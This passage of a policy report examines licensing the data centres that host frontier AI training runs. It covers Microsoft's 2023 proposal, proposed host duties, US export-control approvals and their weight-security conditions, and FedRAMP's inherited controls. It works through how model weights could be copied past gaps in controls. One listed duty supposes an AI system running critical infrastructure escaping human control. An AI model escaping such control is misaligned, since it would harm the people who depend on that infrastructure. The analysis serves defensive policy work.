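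The missing duty would matter most after a theft that only the host could detect. Suppose a landlord's technician copies part of a checkpoint at a site that a developer reaches through two other companies. The EU's five-day limit starts when the developer becomes aware of the theft, but neither the code nor SB 53 obliges the landlord to tell the developer. Even if the developer found out, California would require it to report the theft only if somebody had died or been injured as a result.

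## Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license data centres as well as models

If a cloud host held its own licence, the regulator could require it to report a theft directly. The clearest published proposal for such a licence is Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published on 25 May 2023. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to license the most capable models. Microsoft endorsed that idea, along with a new agency to run the licensing, and proposed a second licence for the companies that operate the data centres.

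Microsoft wanted data centres to be licensed mainly as a way to enforce the licensing of models. Highly capable models need large data centres full of specialised chips, so a regulator could use the data centres to check whether developers had their licences. Microsoft also proposed several duties for data centre operators, including protecting the models from attackers.

### What each licence would require

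A developer would tell the regulator before starting a large training run, assess the model's risks, and have both its own and outside experts test the model before release. A data-centre operator would have to meet technical requirements for cybersecurity, physical security, "safety architecture" and possibly compliance with export controls. After receiving its licence, the operator would have continuing duties:

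- Protect highly capable models from attack, and keep exchanging threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) with the developer and the regulator.
- Know who is using a model in sensitive cases, and perhaps report any use of computing power large enough to be a frontier training run.
- Help to enforce export controls.
- Be able to step in when an AI system that runs critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, escapes human control and the application's own safeguards fail.

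Sharing threat intelligence would help most with protecting weights. During the break-ins at AI platforms in autumn 2026, a regulator that received each host's warnings could have passed them to the other hosts. But Microsoft's proposal set no deadline for sharing warnings, and criminals tested some of the stolen keys within half an hour.

The developer's matching duty is to "know the cloud" on which its models run. Microsoft adapted the phrase from "know your customer", the rule that banks must check who their clients are. The developer would have to use licensed data centres or build its own to the same technical standards. Meta would therefore need both the model and data centre licences for Prometheus.

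Microsoft was inconsistent about whether the host's licence covers training. The sentence proposing the licence refers to data centres used for "testing or deployment", but a chart in the same document has "training and deployment". Other passages refer to the data centres where developers build their models, so Microsoft probably meant to include training. A law that copied the narrower wording would leave the host unlicensed throughout the training run, even though the weights already need protection then.

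Microsoft called these early ideas. The proposal sets no minimum level of security, and it doesn't settle who would inspect the data centres or what a developer should do if its host lost its licence halfway through a training run.

### Four jobs for the host

Heim and colleagues described the host's role in more detail a year later. They want hosts to secure AI systems, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify what those customers report, and cut off customers who break the rules.

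A security-conscious host and a careful developer can together stop most opportunistic attackers, but Heim and colleagues think current measures are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed groups. Hosts have a commercial reason to protect their customers, but a stolen frontier model could also harm people who have no contract with the host or the developer. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest making stronger security a legal duty, and point out that American law already sets security requirements for data centres that handle health records and defence data.

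Heim and colleagues insist that the host's duties complement the developer's rather than replace them. The Capital One breach shows why both are needed. Even if AWS had held a licence and met every condition in it, the bank's badly configured firewall would still have let the intruder in.

Record keeping is the easiest of the four jobs because hosts already collect the data for billing. If each GPU in the earlier cluster of 16,000 can perform 10^15 operations per second, the cluster can perform at most 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds). That is just above the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. Real training runs fall well short of the hardware's maximum, so a host can't prove from billing data alone that a customer crossed the threshold, but it can identify which customer to ask.

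Verification is harder. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software classified AI workloads from measurements of the machines and was right 95% of the time. They warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Verification and security also conflict to some extent. Hosts have difficulty collecting detailed measurements on bare-metal machines, and confidential computing is designed to hide the customer's work from the host. A host that can't read the weights is less able to check what the developer is doing with them. It could still see how many machines the developer rents and for how long, how much power they draw, and how much traffic crosses the network. To learn more, the reviewer would need attestation reports from the machines.

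#### Checking the hosts

A host that polices developers needs oversight too. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, investigations and a register of advanced chip sales. They also suggest that governments might license hosts as they license operators of other critical infrastructure.

The paper identifies hosts with close ties to a developer as the greatest concern. Both companies profit when the developer's models improve quickly, so both have a reason to file false reports. The paper recommends extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules that keep the host sufficiently independent of its customer. Amazon and Google, which both host Anthropic and own part of it, would presumably fall under such rules.

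### How much work a host licence would save

Heim and colleagues point out that one host typically serves several AI companies, so regulating the host covers many customers. Suppose four developers each train with the same three hosts. If each developer applied alone, the reviewer might have to examine a host's controls twelve times. If the hosts were certified separately, the reviewer would do so three times.

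The saving is smaller at sites like Abilene that mainly serve one developer, because the reviewer has to examine each building once under either design. The reviewer can reuse more of the work done on the host's company-wide systems, including its login service, firmware testing process and staff vetting rules.

Those systems would have to be part of the licence in any case. When Microsoft published its proposal, the Storm-0558 hackers were probably already reading government email in Microsoft's cloud. They got in with forged logins signed with an old key, which a physical inspection of a data centre would not have found.

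A licence would also have to specify who counts as the operator. Lambda will provide the computing service at the Nueces County site, but if it were the only company that needed a licence there, the company that employs the guards might never deal with the reviewer. The law could require a licence from every company with physical access, or it could make Lambda answer for the others, in which case Lambda would face the same problem of inherited controls that the developer has now.

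Even a well-drafted host licence would leave some questions for each run, as this breakdown of controls from the earlier responsibility matrix shows.

| Control | What the host's licence could settle | What the reviewer must settle for each run |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and technicians | How the host vets staff and logs visitors | Which contractors work at this site |
| Firmware | How the host tests and installs updates | Which versions the developer has approved |
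| Outgoing traffic | Whether the host's equipment can enforce a limit | The limit itself, and whether it is switched on |
| Stored checkpoints | Whether the host discards working keys on time | Who holds the main key |
| Detecting a theft | Which logs the host keeps, and for how long | Who compares them with the planned transfers |

The entries on outgoing traffic show how both companies can be licensed without either putting a control in place. The host proves to the licensing body that its network equipment can limit traffic to 10 megabits per second. The developer's application describes a policy of limiting traffic to that speed. Both statements are true and both companies get their licences, but nobody has told the host to turn on the limit for this cluster. An intruder can then copy the weights overnight, as in the earlier example without licences.

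The reviewer could prevent this by requiring both companies to sign a list of settings for the run and by testing the important ones before training starts. But the host would then be responsible for a particular run as well as for its general standards, which would make it almost a co-applicant. Separate certification probably needs an addition like this at SL3 and above, where more of the protection depends on the host.

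Enforcement becomes harder when many developers depend on one host. Withdrawing a large cloud company's licence might stop several training runs by developers that had done nothing wrong, so a reviewer might hesitate to act on anything short of a disaster. The reviewer would need milder penalties, such as fines, or a ban on new runs while existing ones continued under closer supervision.

### Market concentration and Microsoft's own interest

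Microsoft expected licensing to leave developers with several hosts to choose from, but that depends on what the licence costs. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for SL3 alone, designed for an organisation to introduce over six to twelve months. Much of that work costs about the same for a small company as for a large one, so hosts with fewer sites would pay more per site. If the work cost a hypothetical $50 million, a host with 20 sites would pay $2.5 million per site, while a host with one site would pay the full $50 million.

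Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because the rules would apply only to hosts with very large clusters and to customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They also warn that such requirements could keep smaller companies out and concentrate power in the largest cloud providers. Both could be right, because the rules might exclude only a few companies, but if those were specialists such as Lambda and Crusoe, a developer like Anthropic would have fewer alternatives to hosts that also build rival models.

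Some small hosts may deserve to be excluded, because a poorly guarded data centre is vulnerable to theft even if it adds competition. The regulator could avoid unnecessary barriers by licensing individual sites, so that a small company could qualify with one secure data centre. Heim and colleagues also suggest that public bodies set the standards and help provide free tools for meeting them.

Microsoft had an interest in the proposal. It sells cloud computing, and by 2023 it had built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI's exclusive use. A company that already spends heavily on security would get a licence more easily than most of its competitors.

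Microsoft's proposal was less self-serving than it could have been. It would let developers license their own data centres, and it said that operators of critical infrastructure need not use a large cloud company. But very few developers can afford to build at this scale. Microsoft's commercial interest is a good reason not to let cloud companies write the security standard by themselves, but it does not refute the argument for having a standard.

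### A host licence that other countries accept

Microsoft argued that countries should cooperate on licensing, partly because a developer can move weights to another country in hours. Heim and colleagues add that if one country acted alone, hosts and developers might move to places with weaker rules. They compare this to Ireland's use of low corporate taxes to attract multinationals.

Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and presses countries to apply them. Countries might have to join before they could buy advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar plan in which an international agency certifies each country's rules, and countries without certified rules can't import the chips. Both plans depend on the chip-making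 countries agreeing and keeping their technical lead. Heim and colleagues also warn that withholding chips could damage the American chip industry.

Under an international system, the regulator of a developer that trains abroad would have to accept a host licence issued by another government. That would require a lot of trust, because governments can order hosts to hand over data. Heim and colleagues cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges Chinese companies to assist the state, and American surveillance orders that gave the US government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. A host could meet every security standard and still have to obey such an order. Confidential computing would help, since a host can't easily hand over weights it can't read, but the host would still have physical access to the machines.

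### What later proposals do about hosts

Congress has not adopted either of Microsoft's licences. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the proposal, contained a much weaker version of the idea. It required companies to report the location and total power of very large computing clusters, but not to get them approved. It also started work on rules that would require cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained frontier models. The reporting threshold was 10^20 operations per second, about six times the power of the 16,000-GPU cluster above, so a host would not have had to report that cluster even though it could in theory pass 10^26 operations in 90 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

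Licensing lost much of its support after 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts that year, when OpenAI openly advocated licences, with a later period in which the federal government opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Microsoft's current guidance for Azure customers describes a commercial division of work, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft would still support a licence for hosts.

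Belfield's plan would regulate data centres as well as developers. Companies would first notify the government of frontier training runs, and might eventually need a regulator's approval for each one. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres were being used, and might later inspect the centres. If a run broke the rules, both the developer and the data centre could face sanctions. Unlike Microsoft, Belfield would not require the data centre to hold a licence before it could be punished for its part in a run.

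In 2026 the US government began to control some models without a licensing law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls this a "de facto" licensing scheme. The Trump administration in effect limited the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June, and it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Both steps concerned the release of models the companies had already trained.

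The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing such models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. They also could not tell whether it contained any conditions for hosts.

Two proposals in Congress would license auditors of frontier developers. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a June draft under which a federal AI office would license independent organisations to audit developers' compliance with transparency rules. The FRONTIER Act would have a new Commerce Department official license and oversee similar organisations, according to a July summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *Frontier Act Section by Section*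 (2026).

Other proposals focus on developers. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would make deployment conditional on compliance and impose steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises, would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly. Senator Cantwell's framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would require developers to give auditors the access they need to assess risks.

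An auditor checking how well the weights are protected would need access to the host's buildings, which a developer that rents its machines cannot grant alone. A law could give auditors a right to enter the host's premises, or forbid developers to train at sites that refuse auditors entry. The second option would rely on the developer's buying power and would not require a separate licence for the host.

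Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would affect hosts differently. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a framework she released in October but had not yet introduced as a bill. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their right to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their company was complying. The framework does not define "AI company", so a company that only rents out machines may or may not need a charter. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear.

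Under Jayapal's framework, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. Microsoft's proposal would have let a developer license its own data centre. Under Jayapal's rule, Google and Amazon could no longer train models in data centres they own, and Meta would have to give up either Prometheus or its models. This would remove the conflict of interest for hosts that also build rival models. But every frontier developer would depend on another company for physical security, so every training licence application would include inherited controls.

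## US export approvals for data centres, 2024 to 2026

Export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad, are the closest the United States has come to licensing AI hosts. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the requirement to dozens of other countries. A company that wants to build a large data centre in one of those countries has to satisfy an American regulator before the chips arrive. The regulator can ask about the company's guards, staff and customers.

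These approvals are narrower than the host licence Microsoft proposed in 2023. They apply only when chips cross a border, so the Abilene site needs none, and their main purpose is to keep computing power away from China and other rivals. But in January 2025 Commerce attached detailed rules on protecting model weights. Four months later, before any host had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw them.

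### The validated end user programme

A validated end user is a buyer that the US Commerce Department has checked in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without applying for a licence each time. Commerce already ran such a programme for China and India, and it added a version for data centres by a rule published on 2 October 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The new version covered data centres in any country to which AI chip exports required a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

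Either the data centre's operator or a company supplying it could apply, and Commerce expected only ten applications. An applicant had to disclose:

- its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented this
- its ownership, and any business with organisations on American sanctions or export blacklists
- its rules for entering the building and logging in, its vetting of staff, its monitoring and its plan for handling incidents
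- its network design, service providers and suppliers.

The applicant also had to accept on-site reviews by American officials, who could check for missing chips and misuse of the computing power. The host country's government had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy made the decision, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control agency.

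Approval let suppliers send the listed equipment to the named data centres without individual licences. The host could not transfer the chips to another company, even in the same country, without separate permission. Twice a year it had to report its stock of chips, its customers and what each customer used the machines for. The Commerce Department could suspend or revoke the approval. A company that failed to get approval could still apply for individual licences, so approval sped up access to chips but was not a general permit to operate.

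The customer reports would help a reviewer find out who trains models and where. The programme was less helpful on security because Commerce set no minimum security level, tailored its conditions to each applicant, and did not mention customers' model weights in the application questions.

### Two kinds of approval under the diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, appeared in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but companies based in 18 partner countries, such as Britain, Germany and Japan, could generally buy the chips after certifying how they would use them. For large data centres elsewhere, the rule split the validated end user programme into two approvals.

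Companies based in the United States or a partner country could get a universal approval, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They could place at most a quarter of their AI computing power outside the United States and its partners, and at most 7% in any one such country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

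Companies from nearly every country could apply for a national approval, but each approval covered only one country and capped the computing power there. The 2027 cap was equivalent to about 320,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The Commerce Department chose the caps to keep the approved clusters about a year behind the size needed for the most advanced models.

Commerce recognised that one company may own the building, another may guard it, and others may own or run the chips. It made the owner of the chips the main applicant. If a different company operated the chips, that company needed its own approval. An owner that could not vouch for every condition had to name the other companies involved and get signed commitments from them. If several companies owned and operated a site under a national approval, they were to apply jointly.

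The rule therefore combined parts of all three licensing designs. At a foreign site with a chain of companies like the one in Nueces County, the cloud operator would have answered directly to Commerce. A signed commitment would have covered the landlord's guards, so Commerce would at least have known who employed them. The developer, as a customer, had no part in the host's application.

### What an approved host had to protect

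Hosts had to meet security requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services. They also had to meet nine named controls from the government catalogue that FedRAMP uses, including one on staff who work for outside providers. An accredited assessor had to attest every year that the host complied, and the host had to make the attestation available to Commerce.

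The table separates the conditions that protected weights from those that kept chips out of the wrong hands.

| Area | What the host had to do | What this protected |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Meet the FedRAMP High conditions and obtain the yearly attestation | Weights and other data; partly chips |
| Building | Provide round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response; have no windows in server areas; detect tampering | Both |
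| Staff | Vet everyone with access to the site or its systems; run a programme against insider threats | Both |
| Weight storage | Use devices that no other organisation uses; limit how fast data can leave | Weights |
| Weight location | Keep the most advanced weights in approved places | Weights |
| Ownership | Show that no embargoed country could control or influence the company | Both, indirectly |
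| Supply chain | Avoid advanced chips and network equipment from embargoed countries; track shipments and inspect them on arrival | Mainly chips; clean equipment also helps to protect weights |
| Chip accounting | Report chip numbers twice a year; control disposal | Chips |
| Geographic limits | Stay within the caps on computing power | Chips |

The conditions on storing model weights were the most relevant to a training licence. The host had to review every route by which someone could reach the weights, decide how much outgoing data each route needed to carry, and limit it to that amount. If a thief could extract the weights through a route in six months or less, the host had to restrict that route to a narrow interface, such as one for sending questions to the model. These conditions resemble parts of RAND's SL3 and SL4 benchmarks, though Commerce did not require hardware to enforce the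 limits on outgoing data.

For the 2-terabyte model in the earlier examples, the six-month test covers any route faster than about 1 megabit per second, because the weights contain 16 trillion bits and six months is about 15.8 million seconds. The 10-megabit limit in the hypothetical training run is ten times that speed, so it would not have been enough by itself. If a thief rounded each weight to half a byte, even a quarter of a megabit per second would be too fast. The rule also made no exception for a developer's planned transfers between sites.

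Commerce made the host responsible for these limits, whereas commercial contracts often leave this responsibility unassigned. The host would still have needed the developer's help to choose the limits.

Some of the staff conditions were less demanding than they appear. The required background checks looked for people on US sanctions lists and for past work with the governments or armed forces of embargoed countries. A technician bribed by a criminal gang would pass both checks, so security would have depended heavily on how well the host ran its insider-threat programme.

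The conditions also set no deadline for reporting stolen weights, although the host had 30 days to report chips that someone stole or tampered with in transit. The host did have to tell Commerce if it failed to meet a requirement, which might have covered many thefts, but a competent intruder can sometimes steal weights from a host that has followed every rule.

### The separate control on exporting weights

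The diffusion rule also required a licence to export certain model weights. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes this requirement as the first export control on AI model weights.

The control covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, except models less capable than the best model with published weights. Commerce would normally refuse to let the controlled weights go to a company based outside the United States and its partners.

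An exception let companies based in the United States or a partner country hold such weights in most of the world without a licence. Outside the partner countries, the weights had to be in a facility that met the general, AI-specific and staff security conditions, whether or not the facility had a validated end user approval. Under the exception's detailed terms, facilities in partner countries did not have to meet those conditions. The United States imposed no equivalent conditions on weights kept in the country.

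The threshold also left early checkpoints outside the export control. If the earlier cluster of 16,000 GPUs ran at its theoretical maximum, it would reach 10^26 operations after about 72 days. A checkpoint from day 70 would fall just below the threshold, although a thief would probably value it almost as much as one from day 73. At realistic speeds, the control would apply even later.

### One standard for two companies

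Suppose an American developer wanted to store a finished model in Brazil, in a data centre that an American cloud company owned and ran. The cloud company could have obtained its chips under a universal approval, which would have required it to promise to meet the security conditions. The developer could have used the weights exception only if the data centre met the same main conditions.

If the host then stopped vetting its technicians, it could lose its approval, and the developer might be sending weights to a site that no longer qualified. Commerce could therefore act against either company without first working out what each had promised in their contract.

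The developer would still have depended on the host for evidence. The host had to make its yearly attestation available to Commerce, but no clause required it to show customers. A sensible developer would have negotiated a contract that let it see the attestation and required the host to warn it of problems between assessments.

Hosts also had a duty over exports of customers' model weights. In guidance to exporters, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned hosts about training controlled models for customers whose parent companies were outside the partner countries. The host should ask whether such a customer planned to export the weights and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. If the host did nothing and the customer exported the weights illegally, Commerce might treat the host as having aided the violation.

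This arrangement comes closer to shared responsibility than the EU code or SB 53, which make only the developer responsible for securing weights. But it was designed mainly for storing and using finished models abroad. Outside the United States and its partner countries, an approved host needed special permission to train a model covered by the control.

### Withdrawal in May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. The administration also objected that the rule would have damaged relations with countries outside the list of partners. Neither objection addressed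 whether the rule's security conditions would have protected model weights.

Commerce did not put anything comparable in place of the AI Diffusion Rule. It planned a formal notice and a replacement rule but gave no timetable, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists guidance issued the same day on preventing the diversion of chips and on chips used to train AI models. That guidance was mainly about Chinese access to computing power.

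Hosts had until 15 January 2026 to meet the conditions on general security, weight storage and staff, but the US government withdrew the rule eight months before that deadline. The rule is therefore useful as a detailed example of what a government might ask of a host, but it provides no evidence about how many hosts could have complied, what compliance would have cost, or whether the yearly assessments would have caught many problems.

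### Chip approvals after the rule

Commerce has since attached security conditions to individual deals, most importantly in the Gulf. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to the Saudi company Humain. It said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements but did not list them in its announcement. Microsoft said the same month that it had received licences for its own data centres in the Emirates, also with strict safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell from these announcements whether a host must limit outgoing traffic to protect model weights or only keep count of its chips.

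The published conditions for China are clearer. In January 2026 Commerce began to consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. Applicants had to arrange independent testing of the chips in the United States and show that the buyer would screen customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. These conditions govern how China can use the chips but do not require a Chinese host to protect a customer's weights.

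Remote access weakens any export control that applies only to physical chips. A company that cannot import chips can often rent them over the internet, and export law has generally not treated renting as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control remote access when it poses a serious risk. The bill would still need Senate approval, and would lapse if not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location.

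Neither bill is mainly about securing model weights. Remote-access rules could require a host to identify its customers, and location checks could reveal that someone had moved a server, but a thief who copied the weights over the network would trigger neither control. A training licence could use the same customer records and location reports, but it would need separate conditions to protect the weights.

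### A host outside the reviewer's country

Suppose an American developer trains a model at a site in Abu Dhabi and a technician employed by a local contractor copies a checkpoint. An American reviewer could question and fine the developer, and could also question an American cloud operator. But the technician, the entry logs and the building would be in another country, and American officials would have no general right to enter the site.

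Under the validated end user programme, the host agreed to on-site reviews before it received its chips, and its country's government gave assurances to the US government. If a host later refused an inspection, Commerce could revoke its approval and stop further shipments. That threat is strongest before delivery, because once the chips are in place, the host could probably finish a 90-day run before a shortage of replacements stopped it.

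The diffusion rule covered weights trained abroad if the developer used American-controlled chips. An Indian developer that trained a covered model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips might have needed American permission to send its own weights to Singapore. But American officials could not have searched the Mumbai data centre unless the host or the Indian government had agreed.

Most countries would have even less influence. If a British reviewer had to approve a developer that trained its models in Texas, Britain could not threaten to withhold the chips. It could refuse the developer permission, if British law covered the developer, or make approval depend on a contract that let inspectors into the data centre. That contract would not allow the reviewer to penalise the Texan host.

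An international licence could fill that gap if the host's government agreed to enforce the reviewer's decisions. The agreement would have to cover access to logs and staff as well as the building, and it would need to work within hours of a suspected theft. It should also specify what happens if the host's government itself orders access to the weights. The diffusion rule required hosts to plan against the seizure of chips but not against a legal order to copy a model.

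## FedRAMP and SOC 2: reviewing controls the applicant does not own

A reviewer who cannot enter the host's building has to rely on someone who has been inside. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, offers one way to do this. A SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses a service provider's controls, offers another. Both deal with applicants whose security depends partly on another company.

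### How an application inherits controls

A 2011 government memorandum directed FedRAMP to organise independent assessments of cloud companies, as FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains. An assessor examines a cloud service once, and many agencies can then use the same package of evidence. Each agency still decides whether to run its systems on the service. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that many people, including some in government, wrongly took a FedRAMP authorisation to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk.

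Cloud.gov is a useful example because much of its documentation is public. The US General Services Administration runs it as a platform on which other agencies can build applications, and it holds a FedRAMP authorisation at the Moderate level, the middle of three. Suppose an agency wants to run a benefits application there. Cloud.gov's *ATO Process* describes the steps (an ATO is an agency's "authority to operate" a system):

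1. The agency requests cloud.gov's security package, which usually takes three to five business days to arrive. It contains the platform's security plan, the assessor's report, a list of known weaknesses and the responsibility matrix.
2. The agency marks each control in its own plan as inherited, shared or its own. For an inherited control, it refers to cloud.gov's documents. For a shared one, it describes its own part.
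3. The agency puts the shared and customer controls in place, and an accredited assessor tests them.
4. A senior official at the agency reads the results and decides whether the application may run.

The official doesn't need to examine cloud.gov's platform again, but the assessor has to check the places where the two sets of controls meet. For example, according to *Assessor Overview*, cloud.gov updates the software bundles that applications run on, but an agency has to redeploy its application to receive the update. Cloud.gov could patch everything on time while the application kept running an old version with a known flaw. The assessor can catch this by comparing the dates of the latest update and the latest redeployment.

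In its older templates, FedRAMP lets a cloud company inherit controls only from services that FedRAMP has authorised. If the supplier has no authorisation, the applicant is fully responsible for the control, even if the supplier performs the work. The assessor must also confirm that the applicant can inherit each control, including any that it can inherit only under particular conditions.

Using an authorised host isn't enough by itself. AWS warns customers that inheriting its controls depends on where they draw their own system's boundary. If a developer kept one set of checkpoints with an unassessed storage company, the main host's guards and entry logs would not protect that set.

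FedRAMP is therefore a working example of the separately certified host.

### Counting the controls in a real matrix

The US Defense Department uses a similar arrangement for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the contractor is the applicant, and any cloud company that holds the information must meet FedRAMP's Moderate standard or an equivalent. The scheme's 110 requirements come from a shorter version of the control catalogue that FedRAMP uses. Google Cloud's *CMMC Level 2 Implementation Guide* (2025) sorts these requirements by who has to act.

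The table counts the requirements in Google's lists.

| Family | Inherited from Google | Customer must act within Google Cloud | Customer must act elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Maintenance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Media protection | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Access control | 3 | 19 | 0 | 22 |
| Audit and accountability | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| The other nine families | 0 | 46 | 12 | 58 |
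| All requirements | 17 | 77 | 16 | 110 |

Google lists one media requirement twice and omits another. The count assumes that the duplicate is a typing error.

The five inherited physical requirements cover matters such as who may enter the building, who escorts visitors and who keeps the entry logs. The sixth covers other workplaces, such as employees' homes, which Google can't guard. In a training licence, the equivalent would cover researchers' laptops. Google handles the whole maintenance family, which includes supervising repair technicians and wiping equipment before it leaves for repair, but the customer has work to do on every logging requirement.

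The customer inherits only 17 of the 110 requirements outright, about 15%, so inheritance would save a reviewer less work than the term suggests. But most of those 17 concern buildings, technicians and discarded equipment, which a developer renting its machines would find hardest to check itself.

Cloud.gov's *Compliance & Controls* says that agencies inherit over 60% of controls. That is about four times Google's share, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because cloud.gov counts against FedRAMP's longer catalogue and runs more of the software for its customers. If a licence applicant claimed to inherit 60% of its controls, the reviewer would need to ask which catalogue and service it had used.

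A matrix can also be wrong. Cloud.gov's *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (August 2021) lists 14 changes to individual entries, nine of which correct how much the customer could inherit. Three of those nine gave the customer more to do, because cloud.gov had marked penetration tests, automatic logout and identity checks for local access as partly inherited when the customer could inherit none of them. An agency that relied on the old matrix might have believed that cloud.gov was doing part of its penetration testing. The other six corrections appear to give the customer less to do, so at worst an agency had repeated work that cloud.gov already did.

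Some matrices are also confidential. Google Cloud provides its FedRAMP matrix and security plan only under a non-disclosure agreement, according to its *FedRAMP implementation guide*. A training-licence reviewer would need its own right to read such documents. Otherwise it would have to rely on the developer's summary.

### When a host falls short between assessments

Under FedRAMP's older process, known as Rev5, hosts scan for vulnerabilities every month and have an independent assessment every year. They also keep a list of weaknesses with a plan and dates for fixing each one. FedRAMP calls this work continuous monitoring.

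FedRAMP itself says that most people involved had come to treat continuous monitoring as a synonym for vulnerability scans, and that companies mostly used the lists of weaknesses to accept those weaknesses for long periods. A reviewer who saw a flaw on such a list might have assumed that it was being repaired.

FedRAMP can require a corrective action plan from a host that breaks the rules, and can suspend or revoke its approval. In July 2026 it tested whether hosts would answer an urgent message. FedRAMP (2026) reported that ten approved services, about 1% of the total, had failed. FedRAMP had emailed their security contacts on 7 July, followed up four times and asked the agencies that used the services to help reach someone. The companies had until 4 August to submit a plan, or FedRAMP would revoke their approval the next day. Failing to answer doesn't prove that a service is insecure, but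 a reviewer who suspected a theft would want a prompt response from the host.

Even hosts that answer may take too long to stop a theft. By default, FedRAMP (2026) gives the most sensitive class of services 12 hours to respond to an emergency message with an estimate of when they will finish the required work. The next class has until 3 p.m. on the second business day. Both deadlines are longer than the roughly 4.4 hours the thief needed in the earlier overnight example.

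FedRAMP sets a much shorter deadline for some reports in the other direction. Its 2026 rules require hosts to report certain security incidents in as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A training licence could require the host to send the same report to the developer and the reviewer.

#### What happens to customers when the approval lapses

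When a host loses its FedRAMP approval, the applications that depend on it are not automatically switched off, because each agency gave its own permission and must decide for itself whether to continue. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a May 2026 preview of the new rules, requires agencies to report serious concerns to FedRAMP if those concerns might lead them to stop using a service.

A cloud company built on the host would have a harder problem. Since Rev5 lets it inherit controls only from authorised services, it would become fully responsible for guards and technicians it doesn't employ. It would have to find other evidence about them, negotiate an inspection or move to another host. An agency on cloud.gov would be missing evidence for more than half of its controls.

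A training licence should specify in advance whether a run may continue after its host loses approval, for how long, and who inspects the data centre in the meantime. FedRAMP gives providers three months to correct faulty procedures for reporting incidents. A grace period of that length would let almost all of a 90-day training run proceed at a host whose approval was in doubt. A reviewer could shorten the grace period, or let the run continue only while the reviewer's own inspectors were on site.

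### What FedRAMP 20x has changed

The General Services Administration announced FedRAMP 20x, an overhaul of the scheme, in March 2025. The overhaul left the pilot stage in June 2026, when FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026. FedRAMP now grants "certifications" in four classes, A to D, instead of authorisations at Low, Moderate and High levels.

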